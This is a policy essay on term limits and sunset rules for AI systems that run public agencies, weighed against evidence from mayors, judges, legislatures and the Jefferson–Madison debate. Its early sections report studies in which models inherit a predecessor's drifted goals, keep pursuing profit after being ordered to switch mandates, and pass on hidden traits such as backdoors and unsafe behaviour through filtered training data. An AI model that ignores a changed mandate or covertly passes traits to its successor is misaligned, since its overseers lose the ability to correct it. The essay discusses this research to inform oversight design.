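A new model can pick up its predecessor's errors by reading the record it inherits. Menon and colleagues let newer models take over the simulated fund after GPT-4o-mini had run it for 30 steps and drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had both resisted the pressure when they started fresh, but here they continued in the wrong direction and usually increased the drift. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the versions of the experiment.

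In one version, the correct goal changed partway through from cutting emissions to making a profit. Most of the new models identified the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the unsuitable holdings they had inherited.

The experiment is also relevant to changes of mandate. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, Menon and colleagues instructed it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering switched readily. The models date from 2025, and results in a second simulation, of an emergency room, depended heavily on the setting. Still, a legislature that rewrites an AI-run agency's mandate should not assume that agents that have long worked under the old mandate will follow the new one.

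Training is the other route, and a 2025 result suggests that it can be hard to see. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, then train a "student", which starts from the same original model, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names owls, although the teacher's data never mentioned them.

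Later studies disagreed about how robust this effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the standard opening instructions but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

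Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding, that full training blocks the effect. When they used about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student whose weights they trained in full named cats 3% of the time, while a student trained with the smallest possible add-on did so 87% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Developers often train on far more data than that, so the first finding is not very reassuring. Feng and colleagues do not contest the sensitivity to opening instructions, which is more reassuring because it suggests that a hidden trait may stay dormant in many settings.

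Most of these experiments use harmless traits, such as a love of cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more serious ones: a new skill, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) and a tendency to hack while carrying out tasks. They stress that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour passed to student agents trained on filtered records of a teacher's work. The actions left in those records were less consequential than those in an ordinary model's records, so a student that only copied what it saw should have become more cautious.

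If the benefits agency's supplier trained the next model on unfiltered past decisions, the model could learn the misreading directly from them. The subliminal results matter if the supplier notices the problem and removes every seasonal claim from the training data. That would probably help, but the new model might still pick up the misreading from the remaining data. Nobody has yet shown that a misreading of a legal rule can be passed on this way.

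Models also shape their successors by helping to build them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure is the company's own, and it includes much code unrelated to training. Writing code is also a weaker influence than supplying training data, because people can read and test code. But a model that writes the filters for its successor's data, or the tests its successor must pass, could leave its blind spots in them, and the people checking the work may rely on the same model.

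### Resets that prevent change

Ending an instance and starting again from a saved state erases both the faults the system developed and what it learned since that state was saved, which makes restarting a good tool for someone who wants to prevent change.

Forethought's researchers describe how an institution could use fresh copies of its original AI system to guard against drift. For a new or important question, the institution would start a copy that has had no chance to drift and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case. It could also start several copies, brief each one differently and have them discuss the answer. Systems that need long experience to do their jobs would be supervised by less experienced ones, and the institution would keep testing whether the experienced systems remained loyal to the original goal.

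One proposed test for drift is to summarise the experienced system's reasoning for the inexperienced one and see whether it objects. This test would flag a system that had learned something as readily as one that had gone wrong. Suppose an agent that has handled benefit cases for ten years concludes that the rule on summer wages is unjust. A copy from its first year, which has seen none of those cases, might reject the conclusion, and the institution would believe it had detected drift. Forethought's researchers recognise the problem, noting that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could keep its systems away from troubling arguments, and that even incoherent values could survive if the institution prevented philosophical progress.

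In the two-state model described earlier, such a reset pushes h towards 1 and e towards 0, so the office behaves almost as if its first incumbent had never left.

Whether a reset corrects or entrenches an AI system's behavior depends on whether anyone can change the saved state. If the agency restores its agents every month to a version that the appeals office revises each year, the resets remove drift and the revisions allow corrections. If it restores them to the version from its opening day and has no procedure for revising that version, frequent turnover of instances locks in that version. A rule that requires resets should therefore also set an expiry date for the saved state.

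### Making the successor different

To lower the chance that a successor repeats the error, the agency can choose another developer, have the successor trained on fresh data, or let someone independent of the incumbent choose the successor. Each option has drawbacks, and none guarantees that the successor will be different.

Another developer's model starts from different weights, which can make hidden inheritance less likely. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this inheritance as the student learning a direction in the teacher's internal activations. Part of that direction is specific to the teacher's model family, so it carries over less reliably to another. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between models with different starting weights. However, preferences do transfer between model families when the teacher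 answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers, apparently because faint traces of the preference remain in the text.

Models from two developers may still have been trained on the same flawed public guidance, or one may have been trained on the other's outputs. Switching also means rebuilding connections to the agency's software, repeating the tests, and accepting a weaker model if the incumbent's developer is the best. The agency could make a later switch easier by paying a second supplier to re-decide one claim in twenty alongside the main system. That is 50,000 claims a year, about 500 of which the incumbent would wrongly refuse. The second supplier would have a working system ready, and the agency would also get the comparison of results described earlier.

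Collecting fresh data means having people decide claims again without seeing what the agents decided. A random sample of 5,000 of the agency's claims would contain about 50 wrong refusals of seasonal workers. A caseworker who decides 2,000 claims a year would need two and a half years to get through that sample. Sampling only refused claims would find wrong refusals faster, but would miss every claim the agents wrongly approved.

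An independent selector is necessary because an incumbent can pass on its preferences through its choices alone. In a common training method, a judge model picks the better of two answers and the new model learns from these choices. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a judge with a hidden liking for one animal could pass it on this way. The effect was weak and varied across animals, though a second round of training strengthened it in some cases. Menon and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that advanced models may recognise and favour their own outputs.

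Human selectors can make the same mistake without any hidden signals. Suppose the agency scores candidates by how often they agree with its past decisions. A candidate that reads the seasonal rule correctly will disagree on one claim in a hundred, and will lose to an otherwise identical candidate that repeats the error. An outside examiner would need its own answer key and the expertise to write one, and could introduce its own errors. If the agency can adopt only one of these measures, it should probably choose the independent answer key, because otherwise a better model from another developer would lose marks for correct decisions.

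### Counting systems that copy, fork and merge

All of this assumes that the agency can tell which system has reached the end of its term. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law paper, shows how quickly counting AI systems becomes harder than counting people. In its opening puzzle, agents running on different companies' models have acted together, and an investigator has to say how many AI actors are involved. The questions include whether one group is a single actor or 18 agents with their own tasks and memories, and whether agents that run on another company's model still count separately if they act closely enough together.

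The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each action to a responsible person or company, and thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals. Its proposed solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run, which can hold property, make contracts and go to court. The paper predicts that AI systems controlling an A-corp will share control only with others that have the same goals, because the A-corp owns the resources they need.

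That would give the law something stable to sue. It would also make a turnover rule less effective, because an entity whose members admit only those who agree with them is very likely to have a high inheritance rate. Every model in it could be replaced within a year while its goals stayed the same. A term limit on the models would therefore do very little, and to change those goals a legislature would have to end the entity or its mandate.

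Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in the newsletter *AI Frontiers*, approach the problem through identification. They argue that an ID system must track an agent's genealogy, because agents can split into separate versions, exist as identical copies or merge with one another. It must also work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years. They also propose listing the components behind each agent, including the model it uses. A turnover rule needs such records even to define its terms, though whether they can be enforced is a separate question.

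Suppose no agent may serve more than five years. An operator could copy an agent on its last day, rename the copy and retire the original, or merge a four-year-old agent's memory into one that started last month. If the merged agent counts as new, the operator can get around the rule, whereas counting it as four years old at least gives the operator a reason to leave the old memory out.

It seems better to track the age of each component than to count agents. All copies of the weights would share one start date. Each memory entry and each version of the mandate would keep its original date through every copy and merger. An agent could then contain a two-year-old model, six-year-old memories and a one-year-old mandate, and the rule would apply to each separately. A slightly retrained model would keep its old date unless tests showed that it behaved differently, though someone would still have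 to judge how much difference justifies a new date.

### What the benefits agency should replace

Before deciding what to replace, the agency can test whether its error comes from the model, the case memory or the mandate. A human office cannot test its manual with different staff, or its staff with a different manual, on the same claims. The agency could take 1,000 closed claims from seasonal workers and run them through every combination of the current or another developer's model, the existing or an empty case memory, and the present or a clearer mandate. One caseworker would need half a year to decide those claims again by hand. The eight combinations would produce 8,000 decisions, less than 1% of what the agents handle in a year.

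If both models misread the rule until its wording changes, the mandate is at fault and a new model would be a waste of money. It would be more worrying if the current model got the claims wrong even with an empty memory, while the other developer's model got them right with an empty memory and wrong with the existing one. The error would then have started in the weights and spread to the case memory. The model would have to be replaced and the memory emptied, because a new model would follow the old refusals and the old model would soon fill an empty memory with new ones.

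The agency would have to replace both together. It cannot just delete the case memory, since claimants may need those records for appeals. It could move past decisions and the agents' notes into an archive that only people can read, and leave the agents with the documents claimants submitted, such as payslips and dates of employment. This follows the logic of Wang and colleagues' design, but is stricter about what counts as a record of what happened.

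The test works only for errors that somebody already suspects. For other errors, the agency has to decide in advance which parts end on schedule. A reasonable default would be to invite other developers to compete for each new model, archive old decisions at the same time, and score the candidates against claims that caseworkers decided independently. The mandate needs its own expiry date, since the legislature writes it and changing suppliers does not alter it.

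Any of these replacements, even a perfect one, would affect only future claims. The people whom the old system refused will stay unpaid unless the agency reopens their claims.

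## Setting the length of a term

After the benefits agency decides which parts of its system end on schedule, it has to decide how long each term should last. Every handover takes resources, and it takes more when a human successor has to learn the job. But the longer an incumbent stays in place, the more time it has to pick up errors that nobody notices, and the more time outsiders have to learn how to profit from its habits. The best term balances the resources spent on handovers against these risks.

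### A formula for the best term

Let C be the years of output lost to a handover, so C is 0.5 if a handover takes up half a year's work. Let λ be the rate, in errors per year, at which a sound incumbent develops a lasting error, and let D be the share of output lost while the error lasts. Assume for now that nobody notices the error before the handover and that the successor starts without it.

With a term of T years, handovers cost C/T a year. The chance that an error arises during a term is about λT, as long as λT is well below 1. An error is as likely to begin early in the term as late, so on average it lasts half the term and costs DT/2. Multiplying that by λT and spreading it over T years gives λDT/2 a year. The total yearly cost is therefore about

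C/T + λDT/2.

Handover costs fall as the term lengthens and error costs rise. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2C/(λD)).

An official who needs a long time to learn the job but rarely goes wrong might have C = 0.5, λ = 0.02 (one lasting error every 50 years) and D = 0.5. The best term is then 10 years, with handovers and errors each reducing output by 5%. An AI system that staff can replace with little lost output but that goes wrong often might have C = 0.01 (under four days' output), λ = 0.5 (one error every two years) and the same D. Its best term is about 0.28 years, or 103 days. These inputs are illustrative.

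The formula slightly overstates the harm from errors, and an exact calculation gives 10.7 years and 108 days. The formula fails altogether when handovers are very expensive. A handover gives an average of 1/λ years without error, which saves D/λ, so scheduled replacement is not worthwhile if C is larger than that.

Small mistakes in choosing the term add little to the total cost. If handovers cost four times as much, the best term only doubles. A term twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by just 25%.

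In the two-state model described earlier, term length had no effect on the long-run share of error, because errors entered only at handovers. Here errors arise during the term, and the handover clears them unless the successor keeps them. If each successor keeps an error with probability h, the error lasts for the rest of the term and then for an average of h/(1−h) further terms. The best term length is then multiplied by √((1−h)/(1+h)). For the official above, h = 0.5 cuts the best term from 10 years to 5.8. Even with the shorter term, the total cost rises from a tenth of output to about a sixth.

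The benefits agency would need all three numbers to use the formula. It could measure C at its next change of model by recording staff hours and delayed claims. D depends on a judgment about harm. Misreading seasonal wages leads to a wrong decision on one claim in a hundred, so D is 0.01 if a wrong refusal cancels out one good decision. With C = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the best term is about 3.4 years by the exact calculation. If a wrong refusal counts as ten times worse, because a family may go without rent money, D is 0.1 and the best term drops to eight and a half months. The legislature, not the supplier, should choose that weight, because the supplier benefits from a long contract.

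λ is the hardest number to obtain because it counts errors that nobody has noticed. The agency would have to re-decide a sample of claims by hand every year and work out when each new pattern of mistakes began. Even then it would see few cases, and two new errors in four years would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06 to 1.8 a year. With D at 0.1, the best term could be anywhere from nearly two years to about five months. Agencies that use similar systems could pool their records, but until they do, any term they set is largely a guess.

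The formula also assumes that λ stays the same throughout a term. In human offices it may not, because ties with outsiders take time to form.

### What long tenure costs

In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017) looked for such ties in Italian public works. Italian towns must put these projects out to auction. An engineer sets a maximum price, and firms submit sealed bids as percentage reductions from it, so a smaller reduction means a more expensive project. The two economists matched each of 28,058 auctions from 2000 to 2005 with the mayor in office at the time.

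"Tenure in Office and Public Procurement" compares elections that incumbent Italian mayors narrowly won with elections they narrowly lost, because luck plays a large part in such close results. Comparing new and long-serving mayors directly would mislead, because voters decide who stays. One more term in office reduced the number of bidders by 11.5% and shrank the winning bidder's discount on the starting price by 5.7%. An average project of €540,000 cost about €3,400 more. Local firms won 5% more often, and the largest share of contracts won by a single firm rose by about a quarter.

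They checked this using a March 1993 law that limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms already begun. Mayors who first won office shortly before the law could therefore serve one more term than those who won shortly after it. The results were similar.

Coviello and Gagliarducci found that projects under long-serving mayors ran later, and that towns with such mayors also paid more for standard goods and services, whose quality varies less. Both findings make it less likely that experienced mayors pay more because they choose better builders. The researchers have no direct evidence of collusion. Their finding about repeat winners is less secure than the others, because a check at vote margins where no effect should exist also produced one.

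The measured harm is modest. Over a five-year term, an extra 0.6% on each project adds up to about 3% of one year's spending on public works. If that were the only harm, replacing the mayor would be worthwhile only if the handover cost less than about twelve days of that spending. There is probably other harm, since a mayor who favours some builders may also show favouritism in planning or hiring, which the auction data would miss.

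Judges can become entrenched, and they can also become less capable with age. In *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of U.S. State Supreme Courts*, Ash and MacLeod (2022) studied 14 states that introduced a retirement age of 70, 72 or 75 between 1947 and 1994. They compared each court's performance in the eight years before and after the change with that of courts elsewhere, measuring performance by how many times later judges cited a court's opinions approvingly.

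After the reforms, citations rose by about 25% to 30%, and the judges were three to four years younger on average. The courts published more opinions, and each opinion also seems to have attracted more citations, although that estimate is less precise. The courts that adopted the reforms had previously followed the same trend as the others, which makes it less likely that something else caused the rise. Still, legislatures chose when to act, so another cause is possible, and an opinion can be cited often even if it is wrong.

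A model's weights don't decline with age as judges do, so that part of the evidence is of little use to the benefits agency. But Ash and MacLeod found that youth explained only part of the improvement. Many courts can invite retired judges back to hear some cases, and the better judges seem to have returned. Mandatory retirement let the court, rather than the judge, decide who continued. The younger judges already on the bench also wrote more once their oldest colleagues had left. The agency could copy the practice of inviting judges back by retiring a model from its main role and letting staff decide whether to consult it on particular kinds of claim.

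### What short tenure costs

Between 1990 and 1994, 21 American states limited how long their legislators could serve. Legislatures or courts later undid six of these limits, according to Niemi and Rulison's 2011 review, *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*. The remaining fifteen limits range from six to twelve years, and researchers can compare those states with states that have no limits.

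Supporters of term limits hoped that ordinary citizens would replace career politicians. Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all 50 states and found virtually no effect on the kinds of people who won seats. Most members who reach the limit look for another political office.

The clearest loss was in the legislature's power over the governor. Kousser's *Legislatures Under Stress* (2025) measured how much legislators changed governors' proposed budgets before and after term limits took effect, with Illinois and New Mexico, which have no limits, as a comparison.

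| State | Term limits | Change to governor's request, before | Change to governor's request, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | 16.2% | 6.7% |
| Colorado | Yes | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Oregon | Yes | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Maine | Yes | 26.5% | 19.2% |
| Illinois | No | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| New Mexico | No | 2.1% | 5.1% |

Six states are a small sample, and the averages hide some variation. In California, changes to the health care budget fell from 26.8% to 3.6%, while changes to the higher education budget stayed at just under 10%.

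Cain and Kousser (2004), in *Adapting to Term Limits*, looked more closely at California, where voters had limited members to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate. Under the limits, committees weeded out fewer bad bills, the Senate gutted and rewrote Assembly bills almost twice as often, and the legislature ordered fewer audits of state agencies. New members were still as good at getting bills passed in their first years as earlier newcomers had been. Committees did worse because their members and chairs changed so often that they had little collective memory. Some of the decline may also have come from the same ballot measure's cuts to the legislature's spending, which fell mostly on expert, nonpartisan staff.

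The gains are harder to establish. The 2006 survey found that legislators under term limits paid less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns. *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, an earlier book by three of the same researchers, Carey, Niemi and Powell, reported that they spent less time securing money for local projects and gave more weight to the needs of the state. But Niemi and Rulison quote later research that found term-limited legislators less attentive to statewide needs and less knowledgeable. Term limits disrupted long friendships between lobbyists and powerful veterans, but newcomers depend more on lobbyists for information. Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that the resulting laws were better or worse.

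*Out with the Old, In with the Republicans* reports that term limits also reversed party majorities in state legislatures, mostly to the Republicans' benefit. A rule that removes every incumbent hurts the side with more incumbents most, so politicians will argue about the length of a term partly on partisan grounds.

This suggests that a term can be too short compared with the terms of the people an official deals with. Legislators lost influence to civil servants and lobbyists who had served longer. If an AI system has run the benefits agency for fifteen years while the committee that oversees it changes completely every six, the committee will depend on the agency to learn how the agency works. The legislature could shorten the system's term or let committee members stay longer.

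Cain and Kousser recommended something like the second remedy. They proposed replacing California's limits of six years in one house and eight in the other with a single limit of fourteen years, all of which members could spend in one house. The maximum time in the legislature would stay the same, but members could remain long enough to learn a committee's work. California's voters adopted a similar rule in 2012, with a limit of twelve years.

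### Ages, terms and numbers of terms

With a retirement age, everybody has the advantage of knowing the date decades ahead. Nobody has to tell a colleague that he is failing, either, which Ash and MacLeod consider one of the main benefits. According to Ballotpedia, an online guide to American elections, 31 states and the District of Columbia set a retirement age for judges, but only about one in four departures from state supreme courts between 2019 and 2021 was compulsory.

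The disadvantage of a fixed retirement age is that tenure depends on age at appointment. If judges must retire at 70, one who joins the court at 45 can serve 25 years and one who joins at 62 can serve eight, so a governor who wants lasting influence will choose somebody young.

A limit on how long an AI system stays in use needs a defined starting point. An agency may install a model two years after its training ended, and the training data would not include rules the legislature passed in that time. An age limit counted from the end of training would include those two years, but a term counted from installation would not.

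A single fixed term can't be renewed, so the holder has no reason to please anyone in the hope of renewal. But good and bad holders serve equally long, so a good one has to leave when the term ends and a bad one stays until then.

A limit on the number of terms adds a decision about renewal between terms. The Italian data suggest that this decision does some good. Across all mayors, each additional term was associated with about 9% fewer bidders, compared with 11.5% in the close elections. Coviello and Gagliarducci attribute the difference to voters, who tend to keep the mayors who run auctions better. But renewals also give incumbents a reason to campaign, and incumbents may put in less effort once no renewal is left, as Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) found among state legislators who could not run again.

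A limited number of renewable terms seems best for the benefits agency. It could give a developer a three-year contract, renew it once if the model does well on claims that caseworkers decided independently, and then require a different developer. The test at renewal would remove a model that is visibly bad. The cap would limit how long a model could keep making errors that the test misses, and it would apply even if the developer had become good at passing the test.

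Whoever can change the length of a term will be tempted to extend it. New Yorkers voted to limit city officials to two terms in 1993 and refused to lengthen the limit in 1996. In 2008 the City Council voted 29 to 22 to allow a third term, and in 2010 voters restored the two-term limit by about three to one. Similarly, Louisiana's legislature voted in 2025 to raise judges' retirement age from 70 to 75, by 95 to 1 in one chamber and 31 to 3 in the other. In May 2026 the state's voters rejected the change, with 76.6% against.

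### Staggered terms

People whose terms start on the same day will all leave at once. When term limits took effect in Michigan, newcomers made up 60% of the lower house after the 1998 election and 84% of the upper house a few years later.

Staggered terms spread departures out. In a body of n members with terms of T years, one member leaves every T/n years. The most familiar proposal of this kind would give US Supreme Court justices 18-year terms, so one of the nine seats would open every two years. At any moment, the justices would have served about nine years on average, and at most one would be in the first two years of service.

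Supporters also want every president to have equal influence over the Court. Under life tenure, seats open when justices die or choose to leave, so Jimmy Carter appointed nobody in four years and Donald Trump appointed three justices in his first four. Under the proposal, a president would appoint two justices per term, so one who served eight years would appoint four of the nine, one short of a majority. If a justice died early, a replacement would usually serve only the rest of the 18 years, to keep the schedule intact.

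President Joe Biden endorsed the proposal in July 2024, and members of Congress have introduced several versions, but none has passed, and as of 2026 the justices still serve for life. The Constitution allows federal judges to hold office "during good Behaviour", which courts and most scholars take to mean for life. Some supporters think Congress could get around this by moving justices to other judicial work after 18 years. Others think the change would need a constitutional amendment, which three quarters of the states must ratify.

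Starting a staggered system means giving the first members unequal terms. The first US Senate drew lots in 1789 to decide which senators would serve two, four or six years.

Staggered terms preserve experience, but they also slow the correction of mistakes. Suppose all nine justices share a mistaken view and every new justice rejects it. The newcomers become a majority only when the fifth arrives, eight to ten years after the rule begins. Newcomers may also adopt the view of longer-serving colleagues, as March's simulated recruits absorbed the organisation's code. If an institution is probably wrong now, replacing everyone at once would correct it faster, but institutional memory would be lost.

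Staggering instances of a single AI model would achieve nothing, because they all have the same weights. The benefits agency could instead divide its claims among models from three developers, give each a six-year term and replace one every two years. If only one model misapplied the rule on seasonal wages, it would wrongly refuse about 3,300 claims a year instead of 10,000, and the agency could always compare its decisions with those of the other two. Each changeover would disrupt only a third of the work. However, two claimants with identical wages could get different answers depending on which model handled their claims. Human offices tolerate such differences too, but a court might not accept them.

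### What a term means for a system that works faster than people

A caseworker who decides 2,000 claims a year for 30 years decides 60,000 in a career. The agency's AI system decides that many in 22 days. Whether its term should be measured in decisions or in time depends on what causes its errors.

Some errors come from changes in the world, such as the legislature amending the rules or a new kind of work that the mandate didn't foresee. These changes happen at the same rate however many claims the system handles, so λ stays the same and the formula gives the same term in years. Re-examining the system whenever the law changes would catch some of these errors sooner.

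Other errors come from the system's own activity. Each decision added to the case memory could be a bad precedent, so λ rises in proportion to the number of decisions. If a handover still loses the same number of days' output, the best term is inversely proportional to the square root of the system's speed. A system that works 100 times faster should have a term one-tenth as long in calendar time, during which it would still make ten times as many decisions. A fast system would therefore be replaced too often if terms were set only by number of decisions, and too rarely if they were set only in years.

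A third option is to end a term when a new model generation arrives. Developers such as OpenAI already tie some retirements to the arrival of newer models. The advantage is that a successor always exists when the term ends. But the developer could then lengthen the term by delaying a release, or end it early by calling a minor update a new generation.

The agency could set two limits and end the term when either is reached, for example after three years or four million decisions. At its present volume, it would reach the three-year limit first. If it took over a neighbouring region's claims and doubled its workload, it would reach the decision limit after two years. Like the start date, the decision count would have to cover every copy of the same weights.

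The time people take to review a model's decisions also sets a minimum term. Suppose an appeal against a refusal takes six months. With the 103-day term from the second example, the agency would have to choose each successor before any appeal against the incumbent's decisions had been settled, so it would not know which models were better. It would have to keep each model for at least several months after its first appeals were settled, or find a quicker way to check its decisions.

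## Choosing whether a law or mandate lapses or continues by default

The default is what happens when a term runs out before anyone has decided what should follow it, perhaps because the legislature is evenly split, in recess or busy with a budget. An ordinary statute continues until the legislature repeals it, while a law with a sunset clause lapses unless the legislature renews it. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison debated which default a free people should prefer, and their letters still contain most of the arguments.

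### Jefferson's case for expiry

In a letter to James Madison, written from Paris on 6 September 1789 while the French were drafting a constitution, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He based his answer on a single premise, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it and enjoy its produce without owning it.

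When a man dies, his claim to the land he occupied ends and the land reverts to society. If his children or creditors then receive it, they do so under that society's law, not by natural right. So nobody has a natural right to burden his land with debts that outlive him. Otherwise he could use up the produce of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead.

Jefferson extended this argument to whole societies, which he thought have no more rights than their members put together. He imagined a generation whose members all come of age at 21 on the same day and all die on the same day. Mortality tables gave a person of 21 another 34 years on average, so such a generation could borrow for 34 years when it came of age, for 33 years a year later, and for only one year at the age of 54. In his view, a society's laws can make an heir pay, but no higher authority can make a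 new generation pay the debts of the one it replaced.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson chose as his end point the moment when most of the adults alive at the signing have died. Using a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon, he worked out a society in which that many people are born each year. It would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21, and half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that a nation could not validly contract a debt for longer than that, and that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

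Jefferson did not think the living consent to a law just because they could repeal it and haven't. A power of repeal would be as good as expiry, he argued, only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which is true of no government. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, every proposal has to get past various checks, and factions, bribery and private interests interfere. He thought any practical man would find a law of limited duration much more manageable than one that needs a repeal.

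### Madison's objections

In his reply to Thomas Jefferson on 4 February 1790, James Madison called the idea a great one but found problems with applying it to each kind of law it would cover.

A constitution that the people revised often would lose the respect that age gives it, and each revision would breed factions. Worse, a government that expires on a fixed date unless renewed risks an interregnum, a period in which nobody holds lawful authority.

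Debts were a problem because the living inherit both the land and what the dead built on it, and Madison held that anyone who benefits from those improvements owes something in return. A debt that pays for repelling an invasion benefits people not yet born, and 19 years may not be long enough to repay it. Madison proposed a rough test, that the debts one generation hands down should not exceed the advances it has made to the next.

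Most property rights rest on ordinary laws. If those laws lapsed before the legislature renewed them, Madison expected violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property and people who wanted a new one. He thought even the possibility of a lapse would lower the value of property, and that the value would fall faster as the expiry date approached.

Madison also used Jefferson's best argument against him. The obstacles that make it hard to repeal a bad law make it equally hard to renew a good one. If they are a reason to distrust repeal as a protection against oppression, they are also a reason to distrust renewal as a protection against anarchy.

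Madison's solution was tacit assent, the doctrine that people who do not object to an established law can be taken to accept it. He pointed out that Jefferson needs this doctrine too. The 19-year term depends on counting a majority, but a majority has no natural right to bind a minority. That right comes from an earlier agreement that people born later never signed. Without tacit assent, each new adult would have to expressly accept majority rule, or the whole society would have to pass every law again unanimously.

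The 19-year figure seems to me to fail, because a law made the year before someone comes of age would bind her for 18 years without her vote. The figure also depends on how long people live. An American aged 21 can now expect nearly 60 more years, so the same reasoning would give a term of roughly 30 years. It gives no term for an AI system, which does not die, and at most limits the authority of the people who installed the system.

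Tacit assent also has a weakness, because silence is evidence of consent only from people who know about a law and could do something about it. The seasonal workers whom the benefits agency wrongly refuses may never learn why, and legislators who never hear from them will not object either. Madison admitted that relying on tacit assent could be dangerous in practice, but he thought wise plans of government could remedy that danger more easily than the problems of expiry.

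### When the default decides the outcome

Whether a law lapses or continues by default matters only when neither its supporters nor its opponents have enough votes to act. Suppose a legislature of 100 members needs 60 votes to pass anything, as the US Senate does for most bills. If at least 60 members want to keep a law, it survives under either default. If at least 60 want to end it, it ends under either default. The default decides the outcome only when the law has between 41 and 59 supporters. If a bare majority is enough to act, the default matters only in a tie.

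The default should therefore depend on which mistake would do more harm when the legislature is deadlocked. People lose their income if a pension law lapses because nobody could assemble 60 votes, while a mistaken surveillance or benefits rule that continues for the same reason may do damage for decades.

The arithmetic leaves out inattention, because nobody can count the supporters and opponents of a law that the legislature has not looked at for thirty years. An expiry date forces the legislature to look at the law, but a rule requiring review can do the same without threatening to end it. Later in life, Jefferson recommended something closer to this.

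### Asking the voters on a schedule

In July 1816, Jefferson wrote to Samuel Kercheval, who wanted to reform Virginia's constitution. He repeated his argument from mortality, noting that two thirds of the adults alive when Virginia adopted the constitution forty years earlier had since died. But his proposal was milder than the one he made in 1789. He said he did not favor frequent and untried changes, and thought people should put up with moderate imperfections. He asked only that the constitution provide for its own revision every 19 or 20 years, so it would stay in force unless the people decided to change it.

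Few countries have set their constitutions to expire, but constitutions end anyway. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied the national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that a typical one lasts about 19 years. This matches Jefferson's number only by coincidence, because constitutions tend to end in coups, wars and changes of regime, not when most of the people who adopted them have died. They also found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend, if more groups have a stake in them, and if they are more detailed. The result on amendment suggests that a constitution is less likely to need replacing if people can correct it in small ways.

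Fourteen American states follow something close to Jefferson's 1816 plan and must ask voters every 10, 16 or 20 years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. Michigan voted on the question on 3 November 2026. According to CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention* (2026), a yes vote would have sent 148 elected delegates to a convention, probably starting in October 2027. The existing constitution would have stayed in force unless voters then approved the delegates' draft. Voters rejected the convention, with 75.6% against in an early count of 16% of the votes, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). They had also voted no in 1978, 1994 and 2010, the last time with 66.6% against, according to The Arab American News' *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan’s November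 ballot* (2026).

Voters in other states have also rejected constitutional conventions. Alaska asks its voters every 10 years whether to hold one, and they overwhelmingly refused in 2022, as did voters in Missouri and New Hampshire, according to AP's *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention*. New York asks every 20 years, and Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reports that voters "resoundingly defeated" the question in 2017. The last convention to result from an automatic ballot question met in Rhode Island in 1986.

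These votes do not prove that people are content with their constitutions. Opponents in several states argued that a convention would let well-funded interests undo existing rights, and that legislators or voters could already amend the constitution one topic at a time. One group in Alaska raised more than $4.5 million to fight the proposal. Supporters answered that a convention can do no harm, since voters must approve whatever it produces. But people must vote on whether to open the entire document before there is a draft to compare it with, and many who want one particular change will reasonably decline to risk others.

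The counting rule also affects the outcome. Michigan once required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so skipping the question had the same effect as voting no. Voters changed that rule in 1960 and the following April approved a convention, which wrote the state's current constitution. In Maryland in 2010, about 54% of those who answered the question voted for a convention, but the proposal failed because the state counted blank ballots against it.

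An AI-run agency could use the same device, with a scheduled public vote and a mandate that continues if the vote fails. That would be safe, but the states' record suggests the mandate would almost always continue. Voters or legislators would have a fairer choice if the question named a specific alternative, such as a rival mandate or a return to human caseworkers, and they were given the evidence on both.

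### Sunset laws for agencies

In 1969 the political scientist Theodore Lowi revived the idea of making agencies expire. He proposed that any statute creating an agency should lapse after five to ten years, because he worried that agencies end up serving the groups they are supposed to regulate. Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, took up the idea, and in 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law. About 36 states had one by the early 1980s.

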